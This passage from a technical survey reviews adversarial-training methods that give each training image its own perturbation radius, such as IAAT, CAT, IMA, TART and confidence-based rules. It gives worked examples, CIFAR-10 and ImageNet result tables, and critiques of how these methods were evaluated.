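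Other schedules are less gradual. Fakorede and colleagues train at 4/255 for 80 of 110 epochs before introducing larger radii that differ between examples. Chen Liu and co-authors propose a periodic schedule that grows the radius repeatedly.

The published evidence for the linear schedule covers only accuracy, so it does not establish that the final model has a smoother loss than one trained at a fixed radius. Growing the radius could work because the loss is smoother early in training, because parameter gradients are larger at the start, or because margins stay larger than the radius. Measuring PertAlign and the margins during both kinds of training would help distinguish these explanations.

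Even a successful schedule does not make very large radii worthwhile. At 24/255, the model with a growing radius and the one with nearly constant output both have a robust accuracy of 9.7%. At 32/255, the nearly constant model has the highest robust accuracy of all, 8.7% compared with 3.1%. Robust accuracies below 10% on CIFAR-10 are therefore not evidence of useful robustness. At such radii, some of the labels that training tries to preserve may also no longer be correct.

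A shared schedule also raises the radius at the same rate for every image, whether its margin is large or still close to zero. If the margin is close to zero, the radius soon exceeds it, and the lower bound in the theorem no longer applies to that image.

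## Growing and shrinking each example's radius by attack results

Three methods from 2019 and 2020 replace the shared schedule with a radius for each training image that depends on the inner attack's results. The radius grows if the attack cannot change the model's prediction within a certain distance, and otherwise stays the same or shrinks. MMA, which searches for each example's margin, has a similar aim.

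### Instance-adaptive adversarial training

Balaji and colleagues call their method instance-adaptive adversarial training, or IAAT. Ideally, each radius would be as large as possible without the ball containing an image of another class. No program can check that, so IAAT checks whether PGD can change the model's prediction. It stores one ℓ∞ radius per training image. When an image with stored radius ε comes up in training, the program takes four steps:

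1. It attacks the image at radius ε + γ. If the model still gives the correct class, it chooses ε + γ.
2. Otherwise it attacks at radius ε. If the model gives the correct class, it chooses ε.
3. If both attacks succeed, it chooses ε − γ.
4. It stores (1 − β) · ε + β · (chosen radius) as the new radius, and trains on an attack at that radius.

On CIFAR-10, Balaji and colleagues use γ = 1.9 and β = 0.1, with radii on the 0–255 pixel scale. Each update moves the radius only a tenth of the way to the chosen value, so the radius either changes by 0.19 or stays the same. If the model misclassifies the unperturbed image, they train on it without a perturbation.

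Training starts with a warm-up in which every image has a radius of 8. The warm-up lasts five epochs for ResNet-18 and ten for WideResNet-32-10, a larger network.

### An easy and an ambiguous image

Suppose two images both have a radius of 8 after the warm-up. The easy one has a constant margin of 20. The ambiguous one lies near another class, and training on other images moves the boundary back and forth, so its margin is 6 in odd epochs and 8.5 in even ones. An attack succeeds when the image's radius exceeds its margin.

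In epoch 1, the attack on the easy image at 9.9 fails, so the program chooses 9.9 and stores 0.9 · 8 + 0.1 · 9.9 = 8.19. For the ambiguous image, the attacks at 9.9 and 8 both succeed, so the program chooses 6.1 and stores 7.81. In epoch 2, the attack on the ambiguous image succeeds at 9.71 but fails at 7.81, so the radius stays the same.

| Epoch | Easy, averaged | Easy, not averaged | Ambiguous, averaged | Ambiguous, not averaged |
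|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.00 | 8.0 | 8.00 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 8.19 | 9.9 | 7.81 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 8.38 | 11.8 | 7.81 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 8.57 | 13.7 | 7.62 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 8.76 | 15.6 | 7.62 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 8.95 | 17.5 | 7.43 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 9.14 | 19.4 | 7.43 | 8.0 |

The ambiguous image's radius keeps jumping between 6.1 and 8 without averaging. With averaging, it falls gradually over 15 epochs and then alternates between 6.48 and 6.67. The easy image's averaged radius stops growing at 18.26 in epoch 54, because an attack at 20.16 would succeed.

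Averaging also delays justified changes. A radius of 8 needs 43 epochs to reach zero, even if every attack succeeds.

The final radius depends on the starting radius as well as the margin. With a constant margin of 7, a radius that starts at 8 falls to 6.86 and stays there, since the attack at 6.86 fails and the one at 8.76 succeeds. A radius that starts at 4 stops at 5.14, because the attack at 7.04 already succeeds. A growing radius can therefore stop as much as 1.9 below the margin, while a shrinking one stops within 0.19 of it.

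### Results of instance-adaptive training

The table compares IAAT with training at a fixed radius of 8/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255, with two random restarts.

| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed | Clean, IAAT | Robust, fixed | Robust, IAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20 | 87.26 | 42.36 | 41.16 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.85 | 91.34 | 44.84 | 46.54 |
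| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11 | 63.90 | 19.91 | 17.11 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.58 | 68.80 | 25.49 | 24.36 |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. For the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, other tables in the paper give a clean accuracy of 90.67%. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) says that IAAT eases the trade-off between accuracy and robustness but slightly reduces robustness. Three of the four rows fit that description.

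A smaller fixed radius also raises clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues compared IAAT with models trained at each whole-number radius from 1 to 8. IAAT gave a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of them. Its average radius settled near 11, with some images well above 8 and others below it, so the gain in clean accuracy did not come from smaller radii overall.

A transfer attack makes the WideResNet result on CIFAR-10 less convincing. Balaji and colleagues trained a second copy of each model, computed adversarial examples on the copy and applied them to the original. Accuracy was 58.20% for IAAT and 62.77% for the fixed radius, whereas IAAT had the higher accuracy under PGD.

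On ImageNet, the comparison was with a fixed radius of 16/255. The results for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, depend on the test radius:

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 50.99 | 50.89 | 49.11 | 44.71 | 35.82 |
| IAAT | 62.71 | 61.52 | 54.63 | 39.90 | 22.72 |

These attacks were targeted: each had to make the model return one randomly chosen wrong class. This is much harder than causing any error, which helps explain why a perturbation of 4/255 lowered the fixed-radius model's accuracy by only 0.1 points. Balaji and colleagues report no ImageNet model trained at a fixed radius of 4 or 8. Such a model would probably also be more accurate under small perturbations than one trained at 16, so the ImageNet results don't separate the benefit of individual radii from the benefit of smaller radii.

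### What the warm-up changes

A randomly initialised network misclassifies about nine in ten CIFAR-10 images, so nearly every attack succeeds and nearly every radius shrinks. Training on smaller balls then produces a less robust model, against which more attacks succeed. The warm-up is meant to prevent this collapse. Balaji and colleagues also trained models without it:

| Dataset and network | Clean, no warm-up | Clean, warm-up | Robust, no warm-up | Robust, warm-up |
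|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 89.62 | 87.26 | 38.08 | 41.16 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 92.62 | 90.67 | 41.11 | 46.54 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 68.34 | 63.90 | 13.30 | 17.11 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 75.48 | 68.80 | 13.71 | 24.36 |

The warm-up raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy in every case. The effect was largest for the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy rose by 10.7 points and clean accuracy fell by 6.7 points.

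Shrinkage during the first few epochs cannot fully explain the gain from warm-up. With averaging, five epochs of successful attacks reduce a radius by only 0.95, yet five epochs of warm-up raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy by 3 to 4 points. The starting radius may explain part of the difference. Balaji and colleagues do not specify it for the runs without warm-up, but if it was small, many radii would have grown from below and stopped further from the margin.

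### Customized adversarial training

Customized adversarial training, or CAT (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020), starts every radius at zero and never shrinks it. It attacks an image with stored radius ε at radius ε + η. If the attack fails, the stored radius grows to ε + η, up to a maximum of 8/255; otherwise it stays at ε. Either way, CAT trains on the perturbed image from that attack.

The step η is 0.005 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3/255, so an image's radius reaches the maximum after seven failed attacks. CAT needs no warm-up to prevent a collapse, because it trains at radius η even on an image whose stored radius is zero.

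Cheng and colleagues also soften the labels as the radii grow. They argue that a perfect two-class model would give each class a probability of 0.5 at the boundary, so training shouldn't demand complete certainty for an image perturbed that far. Let y be the usual label vector, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. CAT replaces it with

ỹ = (1 − cε) · y + cε · u,

where c = 10 and u is a random set of class probabilities, drawn afresh so that every possible set is equally likely. With ten classes, the true class has an average weight of 0.91 at ε = 0.01 and 0.72 at the maximum radius. (The paper's pseudocode multiplies u by 1 − cε as well, which is probably a misprint, since the weights would not add up to 1.)

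The main results come from a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The CW column shows accuracy under an attack that uses the CW loss. The mixed version of CAT also adds this loss to the cross-entropy in training. Cheng and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers, so the attacks differ in their details.

| Training | Clean | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 87.30 | 52.68 | 50.73 |
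| TRADES | 84.22 | 56.40 | 51.98 |
| CAT, cross-entropy | 93.48 | 73.38 | 61.88 |
| CAT, mixed loss | 89.61 | 73.16 | 71.67 |

If these figures measured true robustness, CAT would improve on the fixed radius by about 20 points. In an experiment with a smaller network, neither individual radii nor softened labels significantly improved robust accuracy alone, but the two together did, which suggests that the radii alone cannot explain such a gain. Cheng and colleagues call IAAT a special case of CAT without softened labels, although IAAT can also shrink a radius.

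The cross-entropy version of CAT loses 11.5 points when the attack switches to the CW loss, compared with two points for the fixed-radius model. This larger drop is a reason for caution, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that models trained with softened labels tend to resist PGD better than CW attacks. Training on the CW loss closes the gap for that attack, but the model might still be vulnerable to others.

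Their checks for such weaknesses are limited. Increasing PGD from 10 to 500 steps lowered accuracy by only about two points, but more steps do not help if the loss gradient points in the wrong direction. They also tested adversarial examples transferred from ordinarily trained networks, on which CAT kept 88.66% accuracy and the fixed-radius model kept 85.84%. The fixed-radius model lost less than two points from its clean accuracy, so the attack was too weak to reveal much.

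Softened labels can also misdirect CAT's training attack. With cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to class k's score is p_k − ỹ_k, where p_k is the model's probability for that class and ỹ_k is its weight in the softened label. Suppose the true class has a weight of 0.72 and the model gives it a probability of 0.80. Its gradient is then +0.08, so the attack can increase the loss by making the model more confident in the correct answer. Such an attack is likely to fail, and CAT would then enlarge the radius.

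### Increasing-margin training and its equilibrium

In *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Liang, 2020), the attack also measures how far each example is from the boundary. Every radius starts at a small step Δ, and each epoch repeats the same two stages.

In the first stage, the program runs 20 steps of PGD within the stored radius of each correctly classified image. If the model is correct at every step, training uses only the unperturbed image. If the prediction changes between two steps, the program finds the boundary point between them by bisection, as MMA does, and trains on that point too. Unperturbed images and boundary points have equal weight in the loss.

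In the second stage, the program updates each image's radius ε. If the attack found no boundary point, the radius grows by Δ, up to a maximum of ε_max. If the attack found one at distance r, the new radius is (ε + r)/2. For example, a radius of 1.0 with a boundary point at 0.6 shrinks to 0.8, and then to 0.7 if the boundary point is still at 0.6. The radius therefore shrinks more when it overshoots the boundary point by more, whereas IAAT always shrinks a radius by the same amount.

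Ma and Liang picture the regions as balls that expand until balls of different classes meet and a boundary forms between them. They claim that this leads to an equilibrium in which the margins are as large as possible. Consider a small section of the boundary between classes A and B. Let q_A and q_B be the densities of boundary points from the two classes, and p the model's probability for A. The expected loss is

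−q_A log p − q_B log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = q_A/(q_A + q_B). With equal densities, the minimum is at 1/2, the value that the model already has on its boundary, so the loss does not move the boundary. If A contributes twice as many points as B, the minimum is at 2/3, and training pushes the boundary towards B. The radii on A's side can then grow, while those on B's side have to shrink.

The argument explains why the boundary stops moving, but not why it should stop halfway between the classes. Suppose the only training examples are A at 0 and B at 10 on a line, with the boundary at 4. If their radii are 4 and 6, each contributes one point at the boundary, so the densities are equal and the boundary stays at 4. Ma and Liang acknowledge that the classes need not be equally far from the boundary at equilibrium, and that IMA is a heuristic without a theory behind it.

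The common growth rate is a better reason to expect a boundary near the middle. If both radii start small and grow by the same amount, A's ball reaches the boundary at 4 while B's ball extends only to 6. Only A contributes boundary points at first, so training pushes the boundary towards B until the balls meet near 5. In a test with 20,000 training points in two dimensions, IMA's boundary ran close to the middle. On images, missing examples and unequal class densities can prevent this.

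### Results of increasing-margin training

Ma and Liang tested IMA with ℓ2 perturbations, using 100 steps of PGD with two different losses. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius 0.5 | 89.10 | 65.61 | 33.23 | 11.29 |
| Fixed radius 1.0 | 83.25 | 66.69 | 46.11 | 26.16 |
| Fixed radius 1.5 | 75.80 | 62.74 | 48.35 | 33.80 |
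| MMA | 88.02 | 66.19 | 37.80 | 15.61 |
| IMA | 88.22 | 65.82 | 39.80 | 20.50 |

Compared with training at a fixed radius of 0.5, IMA loses 0.9 points of clean accuracy and gains 9.2 points against attacks of radius 1.5. Compared with training at a fixed radius of 1.0, it gains 5 points of clean accuracy and loses 6.3 points against attacks of radius 1.0. IMA therefore makes a different trade-off from the fixed radii and doesn't improve accuracy at every attack radius. Its small advantage over MMA is uncertain, because IMA started from a network already trained on unperturbed images and the MMA figures come from the original MMA paper.

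IMA is less sensitive to its maximum radius than the other methods. When Ma and Liang raised ε_max from 1 to 3, IMA's clean accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.1%, while MMA's fell from 88.0% to 82.1%. With fixed-radius training, raising the radius only from 1 to 2 lowered clean accuracy from 83.3% to 71.1%.

But IMA can also make a radius too large. If no training image of another class stops a ball from growing, the ball may pass the true class boundary. Ma and Liang see evidence of this on Fashion-MNIST, where clean test accuracy fell from 91.6% after 10 epochs to 89.0% after 60, while accuracy under attacks of radius 3 rose from 0.3% to 32.4%. They call overlarge radii the only explanation for the falling clean accuracy, but a network with too little capacity to classify both clean and attacked images well would show the same pattern.

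The measured radii can also help choose a single radius. For CT scans of patients with and without COVID-19, a fixed radius of 10 seemed suitable for most images based on IMA's radii. The model trained at that radius had a clean accuracy of 93.5%, compared with 91.3% for IMA. Both models had about 83% accuracy at test radius 5, and at test radius 10 the fixed-radius model had 53.5% and IMA 57.0%. These differences are small for a test set of 400 images. Training at a fixed radius of 20 gave only 25.5% accuracy at test radius 1, so measuring the radii was useful even though training with individual radii brought no clear gain.

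### Radii that reflect the model's mistakes

The attack finds where the model changes its answer, which may not be where the true label changes. If the model misclassifies an unperturbed image, the attack on it almost always succeeds, so IAAT shrinks its radius even if the image is clear. The radius can also grow too large. Training at one radius makes the model's answer more stable there, so an attack at a slightly larger radius is more likely to fail, and the radius grows again. The model can end up ignoring changes visible to people, as the MNIST classifiers did.

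Only a limit set outside this loop can stop the radius from growing too far. IAAT has no maximum radius on CIFAR-10, and CAT uses the conventional 8/255 as its maximum. Ma and Liang set the maximum by eye, at the point where they can barely recognise the objects in perturbed images. That maximum is too high, because an image's label can become doubtful well before the object is unrecognisable.

At first, the model's prediction for a mislabelled image differs from the label, so the radius stays small and the image does little harm. If the model later memorises the wrong label, attacks begin to fail, the radius grows, and training spreads that label over a larger region. Checking labels before training would avoid this, as would setting a small maximum radius for images that the model learned late.

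### Less protection for difficult examples

Images close to the decision boundary get the smallest radii, although they are the easiest to attack. A test at 8/255 gives equal weight to an image trained with a radius of 3/255 and one trained with a radius of 20/255. If the model already withstands attacks of size 8/255 on the second image, enlarging that image's radius further doesn't raise robust accuracy at 8/255, while the first image may remain vulnerable.

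Such images matter because, in Cheng and colleagues' theory, the bound on a model's error on new data grows with the average of 1/m over the training examples, where m is a kind of margin. An example with m = 0.1 adds as much to this average as 20 examples with m = 2. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a large fixed radius is harmful, because training then sacrifices the examples the model cannot fit. A small radius may therefore protect a difficult example better than a large one that training cannot achieve, though a radius that shrinks to zero gives no protection.

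A minimum radius avoids that outcome. Balaji and colleagues set a minimum of 4/255 on ImageNet, though they list it as one of their measures to speed up training.

### Weak attacks and oversized radii

A failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor, and all three methods treat the two cases alike. IAAT and IMA can later correct a mistaken increase if a better attack succeeds, but increases in CAT are permanent.

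Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe a way attacks can fail, which they call a gradient trap. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD and found that some failed attacks had raised the loss as much as successful ones. In the ten failed attacks with the largest loss increases, the probability taken from the true class had spread over many wrong classes, none of which became dominant.

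Suppose a perturbation lowers the true class's probability from 0.90 to 0.35 and divides the remaining 0.65 evenly among nine wrong classes. The cross-entropy loss rises from 0.11 to 1.05, but the prediction is still correct. Another perturbation lowers the true class to 0.45 and raises one wrong class to 0.50. This makes the prediction wrong, although the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation, and a growth rule would then count the attack as failed and enlarge the radius. Selecting radii with the CW loss would address this, because it compares the true class with the highest-scoring wrong class.

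The number and size of the attack steps also limit which radii the attack can test. In IAAT on CIFAR-10, ten steps of 2/255 can move a colour value at most 20/255 from where the attack starts. If the attack starts at the original image, it is no stronger at radius 30/255 than at 20/255, so a radius that passes 20/255 could keep growing without being tested against larger perturbations. On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues chose radii with a ten-step attack but trained with 30 steps of 1/255. If the ten-step attack used the same step size and started at the original image, it could reach only 10/255, while the radii started at 16/255 after the warm-up. A random start or a step size proportional to the radius would reduce the problem.

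Xia and colleagues also retested IAAT, CAT and other variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They report that robust accuracy dropped significantly and no method passed their evaluation. Their recommendations include attacks that move pixels as well as attacks that change colours, so part of the drop may come from perturbations outside the regions used in training. The retest is still a reason to be cautious about CAT's 73%.

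The original tests of the three methods used PGD, CW, transfer attacks and SPSA, not AutoAttack. AutoAttack exposed weaknesses that PGD had missed in MMA, a closely related method. IAAT's reported gain over a fixed radius is mostly in clean accuracy, which does not depend on the attack, so a stronger attack is less likely to undermine IAAT's gain than CAT's. A stronger attack could still show that IAAT loses more than one or two points of robustness.

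### Stored radii and augmented images

When training uses random crops and flips, a radius stored under an image's index combines attack results from different versions of it. A flip probably changes the margin little, but a crop may cut off most of a bird and leave a patch of sky, making the margin much smaller.

IAAT attacks each crop before training on it, but averaging limits how much the result can change the radius. If the stored radius is 8 and the new crop has a margin of 2, IAAT still trains on that crop at a radius of 7.81. The result also lowers the radius for the next crop, which may show the whole bird. Averaging gives a reasonable radius for a typical crop but handles unusual crops poorly.

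Ma and Liang avoided the mismatch on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST by training without other augmentation, but this sacrifices accuracy on datasets where augmentation helps. Another option is to store a long-run radius for each picture and reduce it temporarily when an attack on the current crop succeeds. This requires searching for the smaller radius, because the margin could be 7 or 2 when an attack at radius 8 succeeds.

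### Cost in extra attacks

Fixed-radius training runs one attack per image in each epoch. IAAT runs two if the first trial attack fails and three if it succeeds, including the attack used for training. With ten steps per attack, IAAT takes 20 or 30 steps instead of 10. On ImageNet, where the trial attacks are shorter than the training attack, it takes 40 or 50 steps, compared with 30 for a fixed radius. Training ResNet-50 with IAAT took 92 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 5,900 GPU-hours. ResNet-152 took 94 hours on 128 GPUs, or about 12,000 GPU-hours.

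CAT uses one attack both to update the radius and to train the model. IMA's pseudocode suggests that it also reuses the training attack to update the radius. IMA needs ten more forward passes to locate each boundary point, which adds little compute to the 20 steps of PGD.

*Adaptive Adversarial Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of DNNs* (Ma and Liang, 2022) extended individual radii to medical tasks such as outlining organs, where a prediction can be partly right. A radius grows as long as the loss on the perturbed image stays below a threshold computed from the losses on unperturbed images. When the loss exceeds the threshold, the new radius is the average of the stored radius and the length of the perturbation. If the attack used the whole radius, the two are equal and the radius stays the same. On heart scans, an epoch took 480 seconds, compared with 476 for fixed-radius training,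 which is further evidence that individual radii need not slow training down.

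## Setting each example's radius from a score

Adjusting radii based on attack results requires extra attacks or results stored over many epochs. It takes less computation to give each example a score, often based on the model's confidence in the true class, and convert that score into a radius with a formula. The score is only a proxy for the distance to the boundary, so two scoring methods can rank the same images differently.

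### A calibration network

Yang and Xu, in *One Size Does NOT Fit All* (2022), use a second classifier to judge whether a perturbation has gone too far. This calibration network takes its features from the model under training, but its own parameters learn only from unperturbed images. After the usual training attack on image i, it assigns class probabilities to the perturbed image, softened by dividing the raw output scores by 2. The score sᵢ is the highest of these probabilities minus that of the true class, so it is zero if the calibration network still returns the true class. The radius for the next epoch is

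min{ε, (ρ/sᵢ) · εᵢ},

where the cap ε is 0.031, or about 8/255, and ρ is the overshoot that the rule tolerates.

If ρ = 0.2 and an image with a radius of 8/255 gets a score of 0.5, its next radius is 3.2/255. If the calibration network then returns the true class, the score is zero and the radius goes straight back to 8/255, so the image can alternate between the two values. Yang and Xu also tried a linear rule, min{ε, (1 − sᵢ + ρ) · ε}, which gives 5.6/255 in the same case. They prefer to multiply the previous radius because they expect this to smooth the changes, but in this example it causes larger jumps. They report only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM when comparing the two rules.

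When ρ was fixed, higher values generally raised FGSM accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. To get the benefits of both low and high values, Yang and Xu start ρ at 0.05 and raise it to 0.2 at epoch 75 and 0.3 at epoch 90.

They explain the loss of clean accuracy under a fixed radius using two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. According to their result, adversarial training in an ℓ2 ball gives a classifier that takes the sign of xᵀμ, which ignores the covariance. With μ = (1, 1) and Σ = diag(4, 0.25), this would raise the error from 2.0% to 16.6%. But the result cannot hold at every radius, because it doesn't depend on ε, and adversarial training with ε = 0 is ordinary training.

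### Radii from output scores and probabilities

*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) takes the score from a separate network, trained beforehand at a fixed radius of 8/255. Images that this network misclassifies get a radius of zero. For the others, the full version estimates each image's margin with DeepFool and divides the images into three groups by margin. The 40% closest to the boundary get the largest margin in their group as their radius, the next 30% get their group's average margin, and the farthest 30% get their group's smallest margin.

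To save computation, Liang and colleagues replace the margin with the image's largest logit (a logit is a class's raw output score before conversion to a probability). The radius is 5/255 when the largest logit is at most 2, 10/255 when it is between 2 and 6, and 15/255 when it is above 6. If the groups kept their 40–30–30 split, correctly classified images would have an average radius of 9.5/255, so the method doesn't simply train on smaller perturbations.

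Fakorede and colleagues use the current model's probabilities instead. Their score mᵢ is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any wrong class. They call it a margin, although it is not a distance. The radius is

εᵢ = exp(α · mᵢ) · 8/255,

with α = 0.58 for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. An image on the boundary keeps a radius of 8/255. The limits are 4.5/255 for a completely confident mistake and 14.3/255 for a completely confident correct answer, and the radii measured on a trained ResNet-18 ran from 4.6/255 to 14.1/255.

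In a second version, the score is the root mean square of the differences between each class's probability and that of the true class. It is never negative, so no radius falls below 8/255. Oddly, an image that the model assigns to a wrong class with certainty gets a larger radius than one whose classes are all equally probable. With ten classes and α = 0.62, the two radii are 9.7/255 and 8/255.

### One batch under two formulas

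We can compare the logit rule and the probability formula on an invented batch of four images with ten classes. Unlisted classes have a logit of zero. For simplicity, both rules use the same logits here, although in practice the logits come from different networks. Radii are in units of 1/255.

| Image | True-class logit | Highest wrong logit | Probability gap | Radius, probability formula | Radius, logit rule |
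|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.99 | 14.2 | 15 |
| Two similar classes | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 15 |
| Faint | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.36 | 9.9 | 5 |
| Misclassified | 2.0 | 4.0 | −0.67 | 5.4 | 0 |

The rules agree on the clear image but rank the two in the middle in opposite orders. The image with two similar classes has a large logit for each of them, so the logit rule treats it as easy, even though closing the 0.2 gap between those logits would bring it to the boundary. The probability formula gives it almost the standard radius.

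Another weakness of the logit rule is that it can give an image a different radius even when its predicted probabilities stay the same. For example, adding 5 to all ten logits of the faint image raises its radius from 5/255 to 15/255. Liang and colleagues found that the largest logit rises with the margin on average, which justifies the rule for typical images but not for images like these.

Liang and colleagues consider it pointless to attack a misclassified image, because the model has not yet learned it, whereas Fakorede and colleagues still attack it, but more weakly.

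### The direction of the perturbation

In *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, Yi, Lai and Li (2026) use a score that has no direct connection with confidence. They assume that images lie near a low-dimensional manifold, so a perturbation has a tangential part, which runs along the manifold, and a normal part, which leaves it. They argue that training on perturbations with a large normal part distorts the decision boundary and lowers clean accuracy.

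Their method, TART, first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code (here 128 numbers) and reconstructs the image from it. Varying one number of the code and decoding the results gives a set of similar images, whose main direction of variation is one tangent vector. The 128 tangent vectors form the columns of a matrix A. For a perturbation δ from an ordinary attack at 8/255, the score is the length of its projection onto the tangent space,

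‖A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀδ‖₂.

Images that score at or above the batch median keep the full radius. The others get a radius of zero, which means the model trains on them unperturbed, so TART never has to run a second attack. An epoch took 507 seconds, compared with 406 for standard training.

Yi and colleagues store two matrices of 3,072 × 128 numbers per image, which take up about 157 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 at four bytes per number. Storing an orthonormal basis of each tangent space instead would give the same score with half the storage. Random crops and flips can't be used with the stored matrices, because cropping or flipping an image would change its tangent space.

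Even the perturbations that TART keeps are mostly normal to the manifold. On an ordinarily trained network, the angle between perturbation and tangent space averaged 74°, and the smallest was 57°. A random direction would typically make an angle of about 78° with a 128-dimensional tangent space, so the average attack was only slightly more tangential than a random one.

The theoretical argument for TART is weak. Yi and colleagues show that a classifier's error rates on clean images and on the training images differ by at most four times the total variation distance between the two distributions. If every perturbation moves its image off a thin manifold, even slightly, this distance reaches its maximum of 1. The bound is then 4, which is uninformative because two error rates can never differ by more than 1, and it is the same whether the perturbations' components normal to the manifold are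 small or large.

A simulation by Yi and colleagues provides better support. They placed classes on a hemisphere, for which they could calculate the tangent space exactly, and embedded it in 100 to 400 dimensions. They trained only on the quarter of examples with the largest tangential parts and the quarter with the smallest. TART perturbed the examples with the largest tangential parts, and a reversed version perturbed those with the smallest. TART had higher accuracy in all 18 settings, both on clean examples and under PGD. With 100 dimensions, four classes and ε = 0.03, for example, TART's clean accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 91.9% for the reversed version, and its robust accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 57.5%.

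### Confidence ranks in one-step training

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, set radii for one-step training, where large perturbations can cause catastrophic overfitting. They sort each batch of 128 images by the probability of the true class and compute the radius from the rank rᵢ:

εᵢ = 8/255 + (2/255) · [tanh(rᵢ − 8) − tanh(120 − rᵢ)].

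The function tanh changes quickly from −1 to 1 around zero, so the formula raises the radius in two nearly abrupt steps, from about 4/255 for the lowest ranks to 8/255 in the middle and 12/255 for the highest. Of the 128 images, 109 keep a radius within 0.1/255 of the standard one.

Zhao and colleagues describe the ranks as descending in confidence, which would give the most confident images the smallest radii. But they also write that these images get the largest radii, so rank 1 must be the least confident image. The rank order is worth checking before implementing the method from the formula.

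The method, called distribution-aware dynamic guidance, also changes the labels of images that the model gets wrong under attack and penalises differences between the model's outputs for two perturbed versions of an image. Its overall results therefore cannot be credited to the radii alone.

### Gains over a fixed radius

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, with AutoAttack at a radius of about 8/255. The baseline is standard adversarial training at a fixed radius for every method except distribution-aware guidance. The baseline for that method is TDAT, the one-step method whose framework Zhao and colleagues adopt.

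| Method and network | Clean, baseline | Clean, method | AutoAttack, baseline | AutoAttack, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration network, ResNet-18 | 84.66 | 88.31 | 43.66 | 44.32 |
| Moderate-margin, ResNet-18 | 83.50 | 85.32 | 47.67 | 48.49 |
| Probability formula, ResNet-18 | 84.10 | 83.78 | 47.95 | 49.96 |
| Probability formula, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.21 | 86.82 | 51.92 | 54.16 |
| TART, WideResNet-32-10 | 81.53 | 83.47 | 35.89 | 36.58 |
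| Distribution-aware guidance, ResNet-18 | 82.46 | 82.67 | 48.06 | 48.08 |

These figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. The three papers that tested standard training of a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack reported accuracies from 43.66% to 47.95%, and that spread is larger than any method's gain. The calibration network's 44.32% would be below the baseline in the other two papers. TART's low robust accuracies are probably due to the lack of crops and flips.

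The calibration network has the largest gain in clean accuracy, but friendly adversarial training, a simpler method, gains nearly as much. It stops each attack early to avoid strong perturbations. In Yang and Xu's tests, its accuracy was 88.26% on clean data and 43.28% under AutoAttack.

Under ten-step PGD, distribution-aware guidance scored 60.44% and TDAT 56.36%, but the difference disappeared under AutoAttack. In a separate test of the radii, Zhao and colleagues removed only the rank formula. At the best checkpoint, this lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point, PGD accuracy by 0.9 and accuracy under a CW attack by 0.3. At the end of training, removing the formula no longer lowered PGD accuracy.

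TART also raised clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. At a radius of 0.01, clean accuracy rose from 49.94% to 53.19%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell slightly, from 25.34% to 25.11%. Using more unperturbed images tends to raise clean accuracy by itself, and there is no comparison with training on a random half of the perturbations, so the benefit of selecting images by their tangent directions remains uncertain for photographs.

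### Which examples should get larger radii

All the confidence-based rules give larger radii to images the model classifies confidently than to those it is unsure about. Liang and colleagues and Balaji and colleagues both attribute the drop in clean accuracy to large perturbations that land among images of another class. Fakorede and colleagues add that a perturbation of 8/255 hardly raises the loss on an image the model classifies confidently, so the model learns little from it. Their proof assumes that a higher loss always comes with a larger gradient with respect to the input. This is true for a two-class linear classifier but can fail for a deep network, which can be steep around one image and flat around another.

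The opposing view is that training should put more emphasis on the images that are easiest to attack. GAIRAT and MAIL do this, but they adjust the weight of each image's loss rather than its radius.

The ablations support part of each argument. They are easier to interpret if we consider enlarging the radii of high-confidence images separately from reducing the radii of low-confidence ones.

Larger radii for confident images improve robustness but lower clean accuracy. Fakorede and colleagues varied α on the larger network. At α = 0.10, every radius is between 7.2/255 and 8.8/255, so this model is nearly a fixed-radius model with the same warm-up at 4/255. Its accuracy was 88.93% on clean images and 51.67% under AutoAttack. At α = 0.58, the figures were 86.82% and 54.16%. The formula therefore raised robustness by 2.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points, so the method's remaining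 advantage over standard training on clean images comes from the warm-up.

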